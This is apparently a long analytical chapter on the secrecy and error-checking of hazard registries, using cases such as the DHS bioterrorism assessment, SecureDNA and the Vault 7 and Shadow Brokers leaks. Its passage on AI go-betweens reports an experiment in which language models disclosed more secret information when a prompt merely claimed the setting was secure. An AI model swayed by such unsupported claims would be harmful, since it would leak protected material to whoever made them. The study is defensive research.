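The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the review, describes how the assessment represented an attack as a tree with 17 stages, starting with how often terrorists would try. Experts estimated the probability of every branch at each stage, and a separate set of models estimated the deaths. Each agent could generate up to 350 million paths, so Battelle analysed the 28 agents one at a time to reduce computation, then merged the results. Secrecy was not the reason for the separation, but Battelle still had to combine separate judgements, much as the keepers of a compartmentalized registry would.

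The clearest error was in the formula for repeated attacks. If each further attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the terrorists stop at the first failure, the expected number of successful attacks, counting the first, is 1/(1 − *p*). The assessment used 1 + *p*/(1 + *p*)². On a visit to Battelle in October 2006, the committee pointed out that if *p* is 1 the attacks never stop, so the answer should be infinite, but the formula gives 1.25. Battelle then offered 1 + *p*/(1 − *p*)², which is also wrong. When *p* is 0.9, the correct answer is 10, but the first formula gives 1.25 and the second gives 91.

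The committee's strongest complaint about transparency was that DHS had divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents, so that the figures summed to 1, and had not reported the total. If detectors and quarantine cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the reported figures would change. Nobody could reproduce a result or check it independently. Hiding the total added no protection, because the figures would have been classified anyway. The committee guessed that DHS had meant well and wanted to soften some stark numbers.

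In *Review of BTRA Modeling*, an outside memo for the committee, the operations researcher Alan Washburn (2008) called Battelle's work a "remarkable accomplishment" given the time available. But he had "repeatedly struggled" to work out what Battelle had done, and asked for future methods to be written in mathematics that scientists could review. He also noticed that ranking threats separately made some defences look less valuable than they were, because they might work against every contagious disease but most contagious agents ranked low individually. People who each see only one entry would likewise have difficulty recognizing a defence that works against twenty.

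According to the National Academies' *The Critical Contribution of Risk Analysis to Risk Management*, the briefings also used some technical terms in ambiguous, conflicting and incorrect ways, so the committee had to write its own lexicon. Specialists in separate compartments need such a lexicon even more, since they cannot ask one another what "likely" or "risk" means.

Other criticisms had little to do with secrecy. Five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) objected in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the experts had estimated terrorists' choices as they would the chance of an earthquake, although terrorists look for weaknesses. They also thought the disease models needed data that did not exist, which gave the results false precision. The committee unanimously advised against basing later assessments on this one.

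### DHS answers its reviewers

DHS (2008) accepted that one equation was wrong but called it a typographical error with no effect on the results, because the ranking showed only relative risk. It reasoned that the mistake scaled the overall frequency of attacks, so it cancelled out when each agent's risk was divided by the total, a step the committee disliked. The error would not have cancelled out for anyone who later used the figures to decide how much to spend on defence rather than which agent ranked first.

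DHS also argued that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities, and that the committee's preferred models assumed terrorists knew which attack would do the most harm. It said that a simpler second analysis had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the ranking. It accused the committee of reviewing the wrong disease model, one planned for 2008. The 2006 assessment had used that type of model for only six of the 28 agents.

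Some of these disputes should have been easy to settle. The committee said it had become more critical because it saw the full report only after issuing an interim one. DHS replied that its security records showed it had sent copies to the chairman and another member at least three months earlier. The experts who reviewed the committee's work before publication could not help, and their review was weaker, because they could not see the classified assessment and had to rely on the committee's description of it.

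There were also few experts to choose from. Detlof von Winterfeldt, who wrote to support DHS's position, had earlier given evidence to the committee. The attachments to DHS's reply name Vicki Bier and John Garrick among its outside experts, and the National Research Council (2008) thanks both for helping to review the committee's report. Such people can disagree honestly with both sides, but they are not new to the dispute.

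DHS later promised, in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, to use all credible and substantiated recommendations in later assessments. The committee may have overstated how much the errors mattered to the ranking, and DHS was probably right that modelling terrorists was open to legitimate debate. But outsiders identified the faulty formula about five weeks after their first briefing, using a check that required no secret information, and Battelle's first correction was also wrong.

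### The botulinum toxin that seemed untreatable

In the 2008 case, officials had decided on secrecy before anyone checked the work. In the botulinum case of 2013, the Californian researchers chose secrecy because they mistakenly thought that no existing antitoxin worked against a toxin they had found. A strain of bacteria from an infant with botulism produced two toxins, one of a known type and one that appeared to be the first new type in more than 40 years. They named the new one type H and withheld its gene sequence. As in the H5N1 dispute, no standing arrangement existed for sharing such details with other scientists.

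Within about two years, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and elsewhere had compared the gene with those of known toxins and found that type H was a hybrid, with parts resembling types A and F. In tests on mice and nerve cells, its effects were completely blocked by antitoxins against type A, which were already part of the standard treatment for people.

The original error came from the first laboratory's tests, but secrecy probably delayed the correction, because a specialist who saw the sequence could have recognized the similarity to type A and suggested another test. The claim that the toxin was untreatable justified restricting the evidence, which left fewer people able to disprove the claim. The same thing could happen to any registry entry that gets the strictest protection because there seems to be no defence against the technology it describes.

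The researchers' caution was still reasonable given the evidence they had, but a better arrangement would have sent the strain and its sequence to two or three other laboratories immediately. In *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, Imperiale and Relman (2017) propose giving access to scientists who could use restricted information to reduce the danger, through a simple, quick application process. For the most alarming entries, the custodian should probably seek out such scientists instead of waiting for them to apply.

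### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

Secrecy does not cause every mistake that people make in secret. The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons is a useful test of how far secrecy is to blame, because two official inquiries later traced its errors. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks, at senators' request, while Congress debated war. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion in 2003, American-led search teams found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

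Restrictions on information caused or prolonged several of the errors. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested on reports from an Iraqi in Germany codenamed Curveball. German intelligence did not let American officers question him. One American official had met him and doubted his reliability, but most of the analysts who used his reports did not hear of those doubts. Curveball admitted years later that he had lied. Analysts also thought that activity at suspected chemical sites had increased, without knowing that satellites had been photographing those sites more often. An integrator who could see both the pictures and the satellites' schedule might have caught the mistake.

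The clearest comparison is the case of the documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. American agencies had copies from October 2002 and gave them to the IAEA in February 2003. About a month later, the IAEA's head told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. Neither the claim nor the documents were central to the estimate, but outsiders took only weeks to settle a question that the agencies had left open for months.

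Other errors had little to do with secrecy. The CIA believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew the most about enrichment, had the same evidence and thought the tubes were probably for rockets. They were right, and the estimate includes their dissent, but the majority rejected it.

The most important mistake was the assumption that missing evidence was a sign of good concealment. Analysts tended to make it because Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors in the past, and American agencies had badly underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War. Several foreign intelligence services with their own sources also believed that Iraq probably had chemical or biological weapons. Wider sharing would probably have removed the claims about mobile laboratories and Niger, but not the central belief that Iraq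 had such weapons. This is what the earlier model predicts when every reader shares a blind spot.

Secrecy did more harm to the people who had to act on the estimate. The government published a shorter version that left out many of the hedges and most of the dissent. Members of Congress could read the full text under guard, but newspapers later reported that only about six senators had gone beyond the five-page summary. The number of people approved to read a registry entry may be far higher than the number who have read it.

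### Duplicate panels and appointed dissenters

One remedy is to have two panels assess the same entry without contact and then compare their answers. Similarly, the two US nuclear weapons design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, have long reviewed each other's work under full secrecy. This shows that rival assessment is possible in secret, though nobody can measure how many errors it has prevented.

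The best experimental evidence on whether separate teams make independent errors comes from software. In the 1980s the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Separate teams tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. A second panel should therefore differ from the first in training, employer and, if possible, country. The 2006 assessment fell short of this because most of its experts came from Battelle, although DHS planned to use a wider pool later.

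Disagreement between two panels is more useful than agreement, which is weak evidence that both are right. DHS cited its second analysis because it matched up to 80 per cent of the ranking, but the remaining fifth or more would have been the best place to look for errors. Parnell and colleagues similarly recommend comparing several credible models and having an independent senior panel guide the analysts and review their work.

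Another remedy is to appoint a dissenter to argue that an entry is wrong. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge the agency's assessments. The unit still existed in October 2023, when Hamas took Israel by surprise. This one failure does not show that the unit never helped, but it does show that a dissenter may not prevent a serious error.

Experimental results are also mixed. A 1990 review by the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that groups generally made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues later compared assigned dissenters with people who really disagreed. Real dissenters prompted more original thinking, while groups with an assigned one tended to think up more arguments for their existing view. These were mostly small studies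 of people with little at stake. They suggest that a custodian should look for someone who already doubts an entry and protect that person's right to object. The Energy Department's specialists were real dissenters but still did not prevail, so the custodian should also have to answer an objection in writing before finalizing a grade.

### Publishing the method and keeping the contents secret

SpillOver's ranking of viruses gave one reason to publish a registry's scoring rules while keeping its entries secret, and cryptographers have long argued for a similar division. According to the National Academies, they hold that a well-designed code should keep only its key secret and make its algorithm public so that others can find its faults. The case of the Mifare Classic, a widely used contactless card, supports this view. Its manufacturer kept the cipher secret for more than a decade, but researchers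 reconstructed it from the chip in 2007 and 2008 and found it weak. The designers of SecureDNA, a system for screening DNA orders, sought outside scrutiny by commissioning a security audit.

If the method had been published, anyone with some training in probability could have found the error in the repeated-attack formula without knowing which agents were on the list. Readers would also have easily noticed the undisclosed total. But publishing the method cannot reveal a false input. A sound procedure would still have accepted Curveball's story, and the botulinum researchers could have published every step of their tests without anyone discovering that type A antitoxin worked, because that required the strain itself. Registries should therefore publish their methods first, which takes little effort and exposes no entry, so that the few approved readers can concentrate on the evidence.

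### Estimating the errors that nobody has found

Two panels that read the same entries can also estimate how many errors both have missed. The method comes from ecologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking what fraction of the next catch is marked. Suppose panel A finds 12 errors and panel B finds 10, with 6 in common. B has found 6 of A's 12, so it seems to catch about half of all errors, which would put the total at about 20. Together the panels have found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain.

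The estimate is rough. If the panels had 5 errors in common instead of 6, the total would be 24, with 7 still unfound. If they had 7 in common, the total would be about 17, with 2 unfound. One debatable decision about whether two analysts described the same mistake can therefore nearly double the estimated number of unfound errors.

The method also assumes that the panels work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. If both panels notice the obvious mistakes and miss the subtle ones, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Suppose another 10 errors rest on an assumption that both panels share, so neither finds them. The calculation still gives 20, but the true total is 30, and 14 remain undiscovered. An estimate of the intelligence agencies' errors in 2002 would have failed in this way if both panels had believed that Iraq was hiding weapons.

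Software engineers have tested the method on documents with a known number of defects. The estimates were usually too low, and one large evaluation advised against relying on them with fewer than four reviewers. A custodian could assign four reviewers to a random sample of its entries and treat the result as the minimum number of errors left in the rest.

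## Answering questions without showing the registry

Letting more people read a registry helps to find mistakes but also exposes more of its entries. Many of the people a registry should serve never need to read it. A company that makes DNA needs to know whether an order is dangerous, and a research council needs to know whether a grant application comes close to a listed hazard. If a system can answer such questions without showing the entries, a custodian can serve thousands of outsiders while approving very few readers.

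The most developed system of this kind is SecureDNA, which a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022 to check orders for synthetic DNA against a hidden database of hazards. It is meant to keep both the orders and the database secret, because customers often regard their orders as trade secrets and the foundation does not want to publish a list of the most dangerous sequences.

### How SecureDNA checks an order

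DNA is a string made up of four chemical letters, so software can treat an order as text. In the design that Baum and colleagues describe, the manufacturer's computer lists every overlapping window of a fixed length in that text. An order of 1,000 letters contains 971 windows of 30 letters. The computer also works out which proteins the DNA could produce and lists their windows too.

The hazard database also consists of windows, taken from dangerous viruses, microbes and toxins and from variants that software predicts would work the same way. The designers delete any window that also appears in harmless organisms. An order is suspect if one of its windows exactly matches one in the database. Exact matching makes secrecy practical because a computer can check whether two scrambled texts are identical without unscrambling either.

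### Why a plain hash fails

The usual tool for scrambling is a hash, a mathematical function that turns any text into a fixed-length code. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can run the function backwards. The manufacturer could hash its windows, the database could store hashes of the hazards, and the two sides could compare codes.

Hashing the entries doesn't keep them secret because the inputs are short. A thief who steals a hashed list of eight-digit phone numbers can hash all 100 million possible numbers and see which results are on the list. A 30-letter window of DNA has about 1.2 billion billion possibilities, but Baum and colleagues still think an attacker could work through them, and one who suspected a particular virus would only have to try the windows in its genome. Mixing a secret key into the hash doesn't solve the problem if the manufacturer and the database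 both hold the key, since either could then make guesses at full speed.

SecureDNA therefore gives the key to a third party, the key server, which helps to compute each hash without seeing the window. The manufacturer first "blinds" the window by combining it with a random number. A toy example, in which every result is the remainder after division by 23, shows how this works:

1. The hash function turns a window into the number 2. The key server's secret key is 5, so the code the manufacturer needs is 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
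2. The manufacturer picks a random number, 4, and sends the key server 2⁴ = 16.
3. The key server raises 16 to the power of 5, which leaves 6, and sends that back.
4. The manufacturer raises 6 to the power of 3, which gives 216 and leaves 9.

The 3 cancels the 4 because 4 × 3 = 12, and with these numbers, raising something to the power of 12 leaves it unchanged. The manufacturer now has the right code without having learned the key. The key server's operator saw only the 16, which a different window and random number could also have produced. The real system uses numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work out the key from the results.

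The manufacturer then sends the finished code to a separate database server, which holds only the hazards' codes and checks for a match. The database's operator learns the order's length and which codes matched, if any, but not the order's contents.

### Splitting the key among five servers

A single key server is an obvious target, because anyone who stole the key could go back to guessing. SecureDNA divides the key into shares, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir, one of the system's designers, published in 1979. It takes three points to determine a parabola. If the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each of five servers holds one other point on the curve, any three of those points determine the key and any two reveal nothing about it. The servers never reassemble the key. Each applies its own share to the blinded window, and the manufacturer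 combines the results.

The servers also replace their shares at regular intervals, which makes old shares useless, so a thief has to break into three of the five servers between one change and the next. Suppose each server independently has a 5 per cent chance of being broken into in that time. The chance that exactly three are broken into is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113 per cent. Including the chances of four or five brings the total to about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single server. If the shares change every two weeks for a year, the chance that the secret is stolen at least once is about 3 per cent with five servers and 74 per cent with one.

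Requiring more servers makes theft harder but breakdowns more likely. In the next table, each server also has an assumed 5 per cent chance of being out of order.

| Servers needed, out of five | Chance that attackers get the key | Chance that too few servers work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

These figures depend heavily on the servers failing independently. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that one software flaw opens all five, the chance of losing the key rises from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, and nearly all of that risk comes from the shared flaw. A custodian would gain more from choosing operators in different countries, with different software and staff, than from adding a sixth and seventh server of the same kind.

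### Limiting the questions

Even if the key is perfectly safe, anyone entitled to submit orders can learn about the list by submitting a guess and seeing whether the system flags it. In Baum and colleagues' design, the key servers therefore limit requests to what the DNA industry could plausibly need. Trying every possible 30-letter window of DNA at 10 billion a year would take more than 100 million years.

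Limiting the number of queries does little against an attacker with one good guess. A refusal would confirm that somebody considers the sequence dangerous, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom describes. A hidden list therefore works best for protecting ideas the attacker has not already had.

The answer itself can also reveal what is in the registry. In the 2024 version, the system replied "accepted", "alert" or "denied", and if an order matched a public hazard, the customer could see which one. If the hazard was hidden, the system would have to withhold that explanation. Laboratories with permission to work on a pathogen can attach a digital token, signed by their biosafety officer, so that their orders for it are not refused. They can also request a token for a particular sequence, but if the hazard was hidden, the officer would have to decide without knowing why the system had flagged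 the sequence.

The database returns a signed, time-stamped statement that it checked a given number of windows against a particular version of the list. A research council could use similar receipts to prove that it had consulted a registry before awarding a grant, without disclosing anything about the entries.

### Who corrects a list that nobody can read

Baum and colleagues write that "by design, no one" knows the readable list of hazards. Their appendix, however, describes SecureDNA's staff following the scientific literature and the news, adding new agents, and curating the entries. In 2024 every entry was a publicly known hazard. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, an independent review by Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), describes the goal as keeping the list secret from everyone except the curator who fills it.

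The operators of the key servers and the database handle only scrambled codes. The designers hope eventually to let a researcher add an entry for a threat that is not yet public, which only the researcher and one approved curator would have seen. They would first wait for outside teams to test the system thoroughly by attacking it.

If only the researcher who proposed an entry and one curator know what it covers, mistakes could last a long time. When an entry wrongly covers a harmless sequence, a refused customer may complain, but the database's operator can find only a meaningless code. Nobody would complain about an entry that is too narrow and misses a dangerous variant. SecureDNA's software reduces false alarms by comparing each candidate sequence with public records of harmless DNA before hashing it, but this comparison cannot show whether the researcher was right about the danger. The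 researcher is poorly placed to check their own entry, so the work falls to the curator, who would probably miss most of the errors.

People may also forget what an entry means. SecureDNA's designers can convert the whole hashed list to a new key without anyone seeing the readable version. This is good for security, but a mistaken entry could stay on the list through every change of key after the two people who understood it had retired. Similarly, the UN still holds Iraqi weapons files that nobody has the job of understanding.

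A custodian would do better to keep a readable copy under a split key and name the people who may open it to check an entry. An early SecureDNA project page assumes that there would never be more than 100 private agents to guard at once. A panel could review that many by hand each year. Such a system would reduce the number of people who know the hazards from thousands to perhaps a dozen.

### The 2024 trial and the 2025 review

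In 2024 Baum and colleagues reported testing the prototype on more than 67 million letters of DNA that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. About 6 million of those letters stored computer data. The prototype would have denied 0.41 per cent of the genes, and it found no match in 96 per cent. The team traced every denial to a close relative of a listed hazard, and the prototype flagged none of the data-storage orders. Each screening took less time than a typical manufacturer's web page took to load. The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run and could screen 10 billion letters in that time. The team estimated that $50,000 of hardware would be enough to screen the world's production for the next five years.

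These are the developers' own figures for an early version. They show that the system seldom bothers honest customers, which manufacturers care about a great deal. They are much weaker evidence about hidden entries, because the database contained none.

In December 2025 Sherman and colleagues published an analysis of SecureDNA's code and protocols. They did not break the cryptography and thought the secrecy of customers' orders was well protected, but they found a weakness in authentication, the process by which the computers verify each other's identity. An attacker who had already corrupted part of the system could have posed as an honest manufacturer and evaded the limits on queries. They judged the risk low, and version 1.1.0 of the software fixed the problem with a change of about five lines.

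The developers told the reviewers that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. In their view, secrecy matters mainly for the few new ones. Sherman and colleagues disagreed, and pointed out that a much simpler design would do if the list did not need protecting. In a registry of future technologies, most of the valuable entries would be new, so a flaw that SecureDNA could treat as minor might expose the very entries the registry mainly exists to protect.

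The developers also said that their main defence against mass guessing is monitoring, which relies on unpublished software and on staff who respond to alerts. The reviewers could not examine this monitoring. They warned that it is expensive and hard to sustain for years, and preferred protocols that prevent abuse. Even with the key split, some trust remains concentrated in the foundation, which issues the system's digital certificates and releases its software.

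### Bringing the program to the data

Exact matching doesn't help someone who wants to compare many entries. For similar cases, medical researchers use trusted research environments. Approved users send a program to a locked computer system that holds the data, and only results that pass a check may leave. Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenSAFELY, which researchers use to study patients' records in England, the SAIL Databank's platform in Britain, and an American collection of records on COVID-19. They would require such an environment for the top two of their five Biosecurity Data Levels.

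Operators organize these systems around the "Five Safes": safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs. The custodian approves each researcher and project, stores only the data the work requires, and blocks incoming internet connections. Some environments publish a log of every program run on real data. Staff often check results by hand, usually to make sure that nobody could identify a patient from them. For biology, Bloomfield and colleagues would also have results checked for dangerous sequences, laboratory instructions and advice on improving a pathogen. They would forbid users to take away AI models trained on the most hazardous data, because a model can memorize its training data.

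The method has worked for health statistics, but nobody has yet shown that it works for very large AI training runs. It is also expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay to build a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

A registry would fit this model only in part. A medical researcher wants averages over thousands of patients, while a registry's users usually care about a single entry. The method would suit questions about many entries at once, such as how many of the 200 hazards in the hypothetical registry a better air filter would help against. The separate rankings in the American bioterrorism assessment hid that kind of information. An answer of 31 reveals little, but if it rises to 32 the day after the custodian adds an entry, anyone who asked on both days learns something about the new hazard. The custodian could limit this by rounding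 the numbers and updating them only once or twice a year.

Someone would first have to record, in a standard form, which defences help against each entry, because a program can count these records but cannot work them out from a page of prose.

### An AI system as go-between

A language model can read prose, so some researchers have proposed putting one between the secret and the person asking. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google (2025) set out a general scheme in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*. In their simplest example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The two agree on a model, a fixed instruction, the form of the inputs and the only permitted outputs, "first" and "second". Each supplies a number, the model answers, and the system erases everything.

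The model would receive a grant application and the registry's entries, and might be allowed to answer only "no match" or "refer to a cleared reader". Restricting the outputs matters more than instructing the model to be discreet. A choice between two answers reveals at most one bit of information, however badly the model behaves, while a free-text reply could contain a whole entry. But 20 such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the design also needs limits on repeated questions.

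The scheme requires a model that retains nothing between uses and is capable and trustworthy enough to give the right answer, and a system that controls and verifies where information goes. Shumailov and colleagues say that these properties are "currently only partially achievable". Cryptographers can prove that a system like SecureDNA keeps a secret as long as certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, but confidence that a language model will keep one rests on judgements about how it behaves. Secure hardware can help by running the model in a sealed part of a chip that the computer's owner cannot read, and by producing an attestation, a signed proof of which program is running. But such hardware has leaked secrets, for instance through the time a calculation takes.

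*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents an economic model of a similar arrangement for an inventor who cannot sell an idea without explaining it and cannot explain it without risking theft. In the model, AI agents for the two sides negotiate inside secure hardware, which deletes the conversation if they reach no deal. The inventor's best strategy is then to disclose everything, even if the agents make some mistakes. The result is a theorem about rational parties and does not show that existing AI models would behave that way.

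Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models adjust how much they disclose to how secure a conversation appears. They gave ten models the role of an inventor's agent answering an investor's question, and varied the evidence about whether the conversation was secure. Over 2,000 runs, another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

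| What the agent was given | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that the environment is not secure | 0.303 |
| A statement that it is secure | 0.445 |
| The same statement, and a passed security check | 0.468 |
| The same statement, and a failed security check | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. After a passed check, seven disclosed more and three disclosed less. One model's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by about 71 per cent. For a registry, the most worrying result is the rise from 0.303 to 0.445, because it took only an unsupported sentence in the prompt. The experiment simulated the security checks, did not run in secure hardware, and covered one reply per conversation, so it shows how these models respond to claims about security, not how a finished system would perform. Newer models may respond differently. Still, a custodian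 should not let the model decide whether its surroundings are safe. Ordinary software should verify the attestation first and release the entries to the model only if the attestation is valid.

Engineers have built some of the supporting technology. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype called CORDE, which runs an AI agent and its language model inside secure hardware, while a separate secure service records what the agent declares it is disclosing. A registry's auditors could use such records to check what information left the system, but not whether releasing it was wise. There is no public example of an AI go-between answering questions about a real catalogue of catastrophic hazards.

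### Listed hazards and unfamiliar ones

The evidence for these systems is strongest where the question is narrowest.

| Question | Method | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Does this DNA order contain a listed sequence? | Exact matching against hidden data | Working system, tested on real orders with public hazards |
| How many entries would this defence help against? | Trusted research environment | Established for health records, untried for hazard entries |
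| Does this grant application resemble an entry? | AI go-between with fixed outputs | Proposals, and experiments on related tasks |
| Could this unfamiliar technology cause a catastrophe? | Assessment by experts | No automated method |

SecureDNA works because biologists had already turned "dangerous" into a list of exact strings. Technologies have no standard description that could be listed this way. Two engineers can describe the same device without sharing a single technical term, and two nearly identical descriptions can differ in the one detail that makes the device lethal. Somebody has to judge whether two descriptions are close enough, and there is no mathematical definition of the right answer to test a model against. Even for DNA, Baum and colleagues expect exact matching to weaken gradually as software learns to design proteins that do the same job as natural ones but have different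 sequences. They suggest logging the dangerous designs that such software produces and adding them to the database, which again depends on somebody recognizing the danger first.

The answer "no match" means only that nobody has listed the technology, as one would expect if it is new, but an official may take it to mean that the technology is safe. A question, like RAND's completed questionnaires, can be as hazardous as an entry, so the system has to protect submissions as carefully as entries.

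An AI go-between could still save cleared readers much work. Suppose a research council submits 1,000 applications a year, of which 5 come close to a listed hazard, and the model catches 80 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. It would refer about 54 applications to a cleared reader, of which 4 would be close to a listed hazard, and it would miss the fifth. The reader would have 946 fewer applications to examine and, unlike a model that gives one-word answers, could explain a decision to a colleague with clearance. The model should never be able to answer "safe", and the council should regularly send a random sample of the unflagged applications to the same reader, who might recognize a danger that is not on the list.

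## Insiders, theft and what to do after a leak

Even a registry that answers most questions by machine needs some human readers, and any of them could leak. Suppose each reader has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking in a given year. One reader would have only about an 8 per cent chance of leaking over a 40-year career. But 50 readers over 20 years add up to 1,000 reader-years, and the chance of at least one leak in that time is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. With 10 readers over the same period, it is about 33 per cent.

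These figures assume that the same people stay for the whole 20 years. If the custodian replaces all 50 every five years, 200 people will have read entries by the end. Former readers can still talk, so counting them too gives 2,500 reader-years and a 99 per cent chance of a leak. Expiring access limits what each person learns, but replacing readers increases the number of people who could cause a leak.

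### How often people leak

There is no good measurement of how often people with access to secrets leak them. The best-known estimate comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), a study of whether large conspiracies could stay hidden. Grimes treated leaks as random, independent events and assumed that a single one would expose the secret. He used three secrets that had come out: the National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from African-American men with syphilis, and unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. For each, he estimated the lowest yearly leak rate per person that would have given at least an even chance of exposure by the time the secret came out.

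The PRISM rate is about 0.0004 per cent, based on 30,000 people and six years to exposure. The Tuskegee rate is nearly the same. The FBI rate is 0.0245 per cent, based on 500 people and six years. All three are far below 0.2 per cent, but Grimes deliberately made them low by counting whole workforces, though most employees probably knew nothing. If only the 28 FBI analysts who specialized in hair had known the secret, the same formula would give about 0.44 per cent.

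| Yearly chance that a reader leaks | At least one leak in 20 years, 10 readers | At least one leak in 20 years, 50 readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (PRISM, all staff) | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| 0.0245% (FBI, 500 staff) | 5% | 22% |
| 0.2% (assumed above) | 33% | 86% |
| 0.44% (FBI, 28 analysts) | 58% | 99% |

In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out a mistake in the paper. When a group shrank as its members died, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out went down over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes published a *Correction* (2016) that adds up the risk year by year. The results for groups of constant size, including the rates above, did not change. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses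 the corrected form but still assumes that everyone leaks independently at a constant rate.

The philosopher Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, raises deeper objections. Grimes's sample contains only secrets that came out, which would make the estimated leak rates too high, but it also counts everyone in an institution as a conspirator, which makes them too low. Nobody knows which bias is larger. The three cases also have little in common. Hagen adds that a leak often fails to expose anything. A telephone company technician and two NSA employees had revealed parts of the agency's surveillance, with little effect, before Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. A conspiracy can survive a leak that nobody believes, but a registry has failed as soon as one hostile person reads an entry. Estimates based on public scandals also leave out thefts that never become public, which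 a custodian should fear most.

### Four breaches

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing some of the programs the NSA kept for breaking into computers. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so the theft may have happened up to three years earlier. Nobody has publicly established who stole the programs, though Fortune (2017) reports that some security experts suspected a group tied to the Russian government.

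One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people out of their files and demanded payment. WannaCry crippled some 300,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. According to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, even a novice could do damage, because the group had released working attack programs as well as the flaw.

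A CIA programmer, Joshua Schulte, stole a similar collection, known as Vault 7. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, he fell out with a colleague and lost his administrator privileges. In April 2016 he secretly restored them, copied the archives of the agency's hacking tools, deleted hundreds of log files and sent the archives to WikiLeaks.

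The CIA learned of the theft nearly eleven months later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the files. The agency's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) could only put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because nobody had monitored users on that network. It concluded that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the agency might still not know. Prosecutors put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. In February 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison, partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse. According to Fortune (2024), the judge said the full damage would probably never be known.

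Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the American government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight components and sold them to a Russian broker. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) identifies the broker as Operation Zero. The sales brought him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and cost his employer $35 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His written contracts included payments for follow-on support. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and on 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker. Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices, but they named no victims of an actual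 attack in their announcement.

The closest precedent for a stolen registry is an intrusion into a system run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The system held chemical plants' inventories of dangerous substances, assessments of their weak points, their security plans, and personal details of workers vetted for terrorist ties. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says that an unidentified intruder got into a remote-access device on 23 January 2024 and that staff noticed three days later. CISA took the system offline and found no evidence that the intruder had gone beyond the device or removed any data. The files were encrypted, and the intruder's type of access did not reach the keys. But CISA still held the security plans of plants it no longer regulated, because Congress had let the regulatory programme lapse the previous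 July.

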